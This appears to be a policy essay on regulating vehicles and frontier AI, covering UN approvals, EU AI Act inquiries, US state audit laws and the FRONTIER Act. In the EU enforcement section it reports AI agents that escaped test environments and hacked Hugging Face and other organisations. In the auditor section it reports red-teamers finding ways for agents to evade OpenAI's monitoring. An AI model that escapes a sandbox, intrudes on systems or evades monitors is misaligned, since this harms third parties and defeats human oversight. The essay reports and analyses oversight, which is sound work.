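The Netherlands proposed a different approach the same month. Manufacturers would run an AI management system aligned with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Authorities would not need to run special tests for AI or issue a new approval for each model update. Improvements, including urgent repairs, would reach drivers sooner, but authorities would give up some of the product testing that makes vehicle approval stronger than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

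### Countries outside the 1958 agreement

Robotaxi companies in China and the United States together had about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the year before. Neither country has to accept a foreign approval, and neither can issue one that members of the 1958 agreement must accept. An American company that wants to sell its robotaxi in Japan or Germany will need approval from an authority inside the agreement, so the UN rules can affect the company through those markets, but they give Japan no authority over the cars it runs in the United States.

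A country can belong to the 1958 agreement without having the means to check cars itself. Australia is a member but issues no type approvals, so it relies on other countries' authorities. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation No. 185 applied to authorities that only receive approvals, Britain's delegate said they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. This spares small countries the cost of hiring specialists, but it may leave them with nobody who can question a foreign safety case.

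### Choosing the most lenient authority

A manufacturer can choose which authority to approach and try another if the first is strict or slow, a practice critics call forum shopping. Authorities that charge for approvals have a reason to keep their customers. The new rules could make forum shopping more tempting, because a lenient authority can accept a weak safety case more easily than it can ignore a failed brake test.

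Tesla's case is ambiguous evidence that companies seek out lenient regulators. RDW had approved Tesla's cars for years, which gave the company another reason to go there, and the 18 months of testing suggest that the review was not lax. But RDW accepted a 50% speed margin that other governments found excessive. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected to EU-wide access based on a single national approval and to a committee that meets in private.

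Article 39 limited the damage a lenient decision could do, because other countries could refuse the approval until the EU vote. An approval under Regulation No. 185 will not need an EU vote. Driverless cars could therefore cross borders with less scrutiny from other governments than Tesla's supervised system has received.

UN experts have discussed a partial remedy for the problems with approvals that cover several territories. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority would have to notify the receiving countries at least 30 days before granting such an approval, and a set procedure would govern disputes. OICA and CLEPA, the manufacturers' and suppliers' associations, oppose compulsory notice but would share safety documents and lists of the territories where a system complies. Thirty days is a short time to study a file that may have taken the first authority more than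 a year, but other countries could object before the cars arrive.

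## The EU's first enforcement against American model developers

Developers can sell general-purpose AI models in Europe without prior approval. They assess the risks themselves, and the European Commission can investigate afterwards. The Commission's AI Office has had formal powers to investigate since 2 August 2026. By October it was questioning the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running programs or browsing the web.

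### What the Act requires of model providers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to both European and foreign providers since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties, which are to document the model, share certain information with authorities and with businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can qualify for an exemption from some of the documentation.

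Models that pose systemic risk carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
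- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* criticises the reliance on computing power to identify models that pose a systemic risk. A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one and pass on many of its abilities, but the Commission's guidelines don't count the computing that went into the large model. A specialised model for biological research might also be dangerous, but the systemic-risk duties wouldn't apply to it if it weren't general-purpose. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

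### A code of practice instead of standards

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what result is good enough. Harmonised standards would normally fill that gap, but none yet covers these duties. The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until one does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

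A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risks and to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It must assess each model against that limit, add safeguards where needed and hold back any model whose risk it finds unacceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that this report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

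The developer still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. But the code requires every signatory to examine certain risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and a public authority sees the results. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach after the signatory learns that its model was involved.

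Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code creates legal uncertainty, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* reports.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, because it creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission says that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance and will enjoy "increased trust", but under the code's terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm Slaughter and May doubts that anyone yet knows whether the Commission would refrain from punishing a signatory after a major incident. One definite benefit is that the Act requires the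 Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which didn't sign, has the same duties under the Act as the signatories and has to show by other means that it meets them.

### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not granted access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported in June.

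The Commission can now take these steps, from mildest to most severe:

1. **Request information.** A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts, and the company must give them access.
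3. **Require corrective measures.** The Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk.
4. **Restrict the market.** It can limit the model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it.
5. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

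The Commission can fine a company without going through every step first. According to Mondaq, giving a misleading answer to a request or obstructing an evaluation can be enough to bring the maximum penalty.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million is higher than 3%, so a model developer with €100 million in sales could in theory lose 15% of its turnover. Actual fines may be far lower, since the Commission must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. In 2026 it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. That fine was well below 1% of the turnover of Google's parent company.

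Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and employees can report to it through a secure whistleblower channel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent scientists can also vote by simple majority to alert the Commission, which can then use its powers to request information, evaluate a model and require measures.

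### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Financial Express reported that both companies had briefed the Commission, whose officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

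The AI Office sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv without naming the recipients. The AI Office asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

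The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's website. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen, in a speech there, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient.

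The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company had received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings, found a breach or fined either company.

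### Whether the Act covers a model during testing

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. In his view, the Act's drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

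An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

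The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it fits the existing rule poorly. The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on where the damage occurs. If the model was unreleased before it escaped, Scannell's reading of this article is more natural.

The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already sold models in Europe, but they could argue that the duty applies to each model separately, so selling one doesn't bring an unreleased successor under the Act.

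It matters which models escaped, because a developer could hardly claim an exemption for testing before release if its model was already on sale in the EU. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

Pistillo, writing before the incidents, examines another possibility, that a developer's internal use of a model could end the exempt period. Developers often use a new model internally for months before they sell it. According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. If European staff were already using the model as a coding assistant, for example, the Commission could argue that the exempt period had ended. But the same preamble excludes some purely internal uses, and the Act's definition of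 a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. Pistillo considers the question open.

The dates could also cause a dispute, because the duties already applied in July 2026 but the Commission could not fine model providers until August. The Commission could avoid this dispute by showing that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

Both companies signed the code's safety chapter, which commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That makes it harder for them to say that nobody expected precautions during testing, although a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope. If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the decision and cancel or change the fine.

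### Staff, trade pressure and withheld products

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, with 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. These teams have to supervise the world's most advanced developers and check training summaries from dozens of smaller ones. By comparison, the Dutch vehicle authority spent more than 18 months on a single driver-assistance system.

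Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because those companies share many of the same risks and the office can reuse what it learns from one inquiry in the next. Touzet also expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The scientific panel can help with technical questions, but most of its members also have university jobs.

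American pressure may be harder to overcome than the shortage of staff. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government will see almost any serious case under Article 55 as an attack on American industry. In this case the Commission can point out that the US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but that may not help if the US government objects to foreign regulators having the power at all.

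A developer can also avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. The law firm Slaughter and May expects that some providers could delay features or withhold products from European customers, partly because running a separate model for each region takes a lot of computing power. The firm advises such companies, and its forecast includes no count of withheld products. The threat still gives developers some leverage, because losing access to a leading model would hurt European businesses. Market restriction has the same drawback, because the Commission would be cutting off EU citizens. It also works badly against models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, because copies stay in circulation after the developer withdraws the original.

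A model that isn't on sale in Europe can still harm Europeans, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use in California could argue more strongly that the Act doesn't apply than one that sold the model in Paris.

### Whether developers changed their practice worldwide

The clearest example so far of a Brussels effect in AI concerns labelling. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. According to Slaughter and May, Anthropic decided to build a text watermark into its models worldwide and explicitly linked this to the Act. The law firm suspects that the cost of running separate regional models was a reason, as Bradford's theory would predict. The European rule thus reached users outside Europe, some of whom disliked it because the watermark slightly affects which words the model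 chooses.

It is much harder to show that the EU changed safety testing, because leading developers had written their own safety frameworks before either the EU's duties or California's SB 53 applied. A company that tests whether a model could help someone build biological weapons may be following its own policy, California law, the EU code or all three. The AI Act may have made some of the promises in those frameworks harder to drop, but we can't tell from the tests alone.

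Researchers have instead looked for mentions of the Act in developers' documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly cited the Act in its privacy documents, and only in a supplement. Providers elsewhere still used terms from the GDPR. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke (2026) found that references to the Act were still rare on Hugging Face. Some developers there claimed to comply, some passed responsibility to users, and others said that the Act didn't apply because their model wasn't general-purpose.

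These studies are weak evidence against a Brussels effect on safety. Developers are unlikely to describe tests for dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy, and most people who upload models to Hugging Face release models far below the systemic-risk threshold. A large developer could change its testing in response to the Act without mentioning it in either place. The studies do suggest that the Act has not yet become a common reference for developers, as the GDPR did for privacy lawyers.

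Foreign governments have copied the Act only in part. South Korea's AI law and Brazil's bill both sort uses of AI by risk, and some American states have adopted similar transparency rules. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, found few imitators and reported that analysts doubt Peru can enforce its two AI laws, which resemble the EU's. Before the Act was adopted, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect, and that forecast has been fairly accurate. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes an alternative in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from one another.

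Europe may end up learning from the United States and Britain about testing the most capable models. The United States has set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to certain models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks such independent testing could have more force than the AI Act, which leaves most testing to the developer.

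## American audit laws and proposals for frontier developers

The first American laws on frontier AI also leave testing to the developer. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Three states have acted in the meantime: California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

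### Three state laws

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Annual revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
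| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois and California use the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations (Cooley, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine is more convincing on most duties, because a developer can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline. The Illinois audit requirement is the main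 exception. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds nothing like it in the other two laws.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own published framework. Suppose the framework commits the company to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards if the model correctly answers more than half of a set of expert questions. The auditor would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and check whether the safeguards were switched on. If the model scored 60% and the company released it without the safeguards, the auditor should report a breach.

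If the company had set its limit at 95%, it could sell a model that scored 90% without safeguards and still pass the audit. To object, the auditor would have to judge whether the framework itself is adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company followed it.

A compliance audit is still useful. A company under pressure to release a model may skip a test it promised to run, and under SB 53 nobody outside the company routinely checks. The framework is also public, unlike the internal procedures behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so outside experts can at least criticise a limit of 95%. But audits give companies a reason to make vague promises, because an auditor can't easily show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

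### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would sort developers into three tiers based on their finances over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
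| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

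A company must pass both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and the department couldn't bring them back in.

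#### Independent verification organisations

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, which the Under Secretary would have to find adequate before granting a licence.

An IVO would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic. The bill provides no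 method for this comparison, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would also examine models the developer uses only internally, which would avoid the EU's dispute over whether its law covers a model before release. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finished report before the regulator saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate.

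A developer that refused access or failed to hire a verifier could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no direct penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

#### Conflicts of interest

The compliance auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would face stricter rules. They would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funders and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

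The developer would still choose its verifier, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. But the bill includes something like Gujarat's backchecks, since the Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to reproduce an earlier finding.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that was merely careless, as French courts found TÜV Rheinland to be, would owe victims nothing. Immunity might persuade more firms to enter the market, but the main penalty for a careless verifier would then be losing its licence.

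#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

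#### The price for the states

In return for a national law, states would lose the power to impose their own requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this preemption clause targets. States could still enforce general laws and child-protection rules. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue over violations of the federal law.

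The bill would impose stricter checks on companies above its thresholds than any state does. But a company with revenue above $500 million that had spent less than $1 billion on AI would have to publish a framework under all three state laws but not under the federal rules.

### Two other designs

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

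The AI body would run its own tests with federal agencies and national laboratories, whereas the state laws rely on each developer's tests. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores instead of the computing used to train them, so it would not miss a dangerous model that took little computing to train. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

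In a June 2026 essay quoted by Coin Insider, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory outside audits of models above a computing threshold. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the release of a model that failed could be "blocked or reversed". Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes the plan as an "FAA for AI", with a federal agency able to block models from its first day.

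The comparison with the FAA is less reassuring after the 737 MAX, because the FAA had full legal powers and still relied on Boeing's staff. A statutory AI agency would also end up relying on private assessors unless its own staff understood the models as well as their developers do.

### What has become of the plans

None of the federal plans has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record of the bill as it stood on 9 September, lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

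Hassabis told Axios that the new watchdog should ideally be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

The White House then chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has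 no formal means of enforcement.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire its auditor and form its internal team by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Under this schedule, the companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, but each can decide how much its auditor examines.

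### Outside assessors already at work

Anthropic and OpenAI already give some outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

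OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In earlier work with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the tests began. A compliance auditor might have missed both problems if OpenAI's framework had never promised to prevent them.

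The assessors can publish what they find, but no law requires either company to act on it or to keep inviting them. Bank examiners, by contrast, answer to a regulator that can fine the bank.

### What the laws change outside the United States

As written, the state laws apply to foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models people in California, New York or Illinois can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. A Chinese company whose chatbot is popular in Chicago could therefore need an auditor from 2028 if it met the thresholds.

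Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that duty, and collecting a fine would be hard if the Chinese company had no American assets. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, but its emergency orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer release the suspended model. That could include an American cloud provider. Like an EU market restriction, an order would do little about downloaded copies.

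Hassabis's plan would rely on access to the American market for enforcement, much as the EU relies on access to its own, and could apply to any frontier model regardless of its country of origin. A French developer that wanted American customers would have to pass tests written by an American body. Axios notes that Hassabis and Amodei both want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Hassabis hopes other countries will then agree on shared standards, but they would be joining a system American institutions had already designed.

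The main benefit for a user in Brazil is indirect, because a developer that fixes a flaw found by an Illinois auditor may also fix it in the model it sells in São Paulo. Under the FRONTIER Act, that user could also read a redacted audit report on the developer's website. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the victims to be American, so a verifier should count deaths in Brazil. But the confidential incident reports would go only to American officials, and Brazil's government would have no right to see them or request a new assessment.

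### The three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it can affect users abroad much more directly. DW reported that Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 mainly for vetted organisations. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

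Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, those safeguards limited help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

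The government had used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. The Commerce Department can tell a company in a confidential letter that a particular export now requires a licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the legal basis was odd because the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the restriction applied to foreigners from every country.

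The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

A software company in Nairobi that had started using Fable 5 that week would have lost access without warning for almost three weeks. It would have had no vote for the officials who made the decision and no part in the talks that reversed it, and Kenya's government had no power to order or end the suspension. If the danger was real, the order may also have protected people in Kenya from cyberattacks, but nobody had to consider their interests.

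The FRONTIER Act would improve the procedure. The Secretary would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting an order, and no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as military intelligence. Only the developer could demand a hearing, so the company in Nairobi would still have no say.

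### Objections to private auditors

There may be too few people who can audit frontier developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the Illinois bill on the grounds that no credible system of independent audits exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Its members would prefer not to be audited, but the shortage is real. Testing a frontier model takes rare skills, and developers can pay more for them than auditors can.

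Lawmakers have made some allowance for the immature audit market. Illinois gives companies until 2028 to get an auditor, and only a handful will need one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) until at least a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed, and IVOs could subcontract specialised tests. A legal duty also gives firms a reason to invest in training auditors, which few would do if every state waited for the market to mature.

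Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has raised a different concern, that large companies could use safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. High thresholds partly address this concern. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a sponsor who says the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

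Thresholds don't help a growing company if its largest rivals shape the tests it must later pass. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier developers, and would write its own secret tests only once it had the expertise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers have already complained about a voluntary federal framework that the government agreed with the largest companies in August 2026 and kept private. Publishing the rules but not the test questions would at least let rivals know the requirements in advance.

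Private bodies may also come to serve whoever pays them. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from financial history that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition to keep verifiers honest. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

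That works only if bad outcomes appear soon enough for a lenient verifier to be punished. Catastrophes are rare, so a verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong and, like a lenient auditor in Gujarat, win clients by doing so.

Public control has its own risks, as the Fable order showed. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) therefore prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The FRONTIER Act would not fully provide that independence, because the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers. Congress could reduce both risks by giving that official a fixed term and having a public body assign verifiers to developers at random.

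## American lawsuits over harm from chatbots

People harmed by a developer's product can sue in American courts, so the law can also penalise developers without relying on an auditor or an AI agency. Families have brought such suits since October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued over her 14-year-old son's death. Most later cases concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some plaintiffs live outside the United States, so the cases also test whether liability can protect people in other countries.

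### Why the threat of damages should make a model safer

The economic argument for liability is that a company will spend money to prevent harm if it has to pay for that harm and prevention costs less than the damages it avoids. Officials don't need to know which precautions work. Suppose a chatbot causes $50 million of harm a year and a better filter would halve it. A company that pays for all the harm would buy the filter at any price below $25 million a year. If only a tenth of the victims could sue successfully, the filter would save the company $2.5 million a year, and it might not buy it.

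Even if every victim sues, the threat of lawsuits can give a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If a $300 million precaution would remove the risk entirely, society would gain $700 million from it, but the developer would lose $200 million by paying for it.

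The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies unable to pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and buy too little insurance, because bankruptcy protects them from the largest claims. One remedy is to require companies to have enough assets or insurance before they may operate, just as most American states require drivers to carry insurance. California's SB 53 requires neither minimum assets nor insurance.

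OpenAI could pay damages for a great many individual deaths. In the current cases, the more important question is whether the plaintiffs can win.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had invested in the company. Courthouse News reported that the claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

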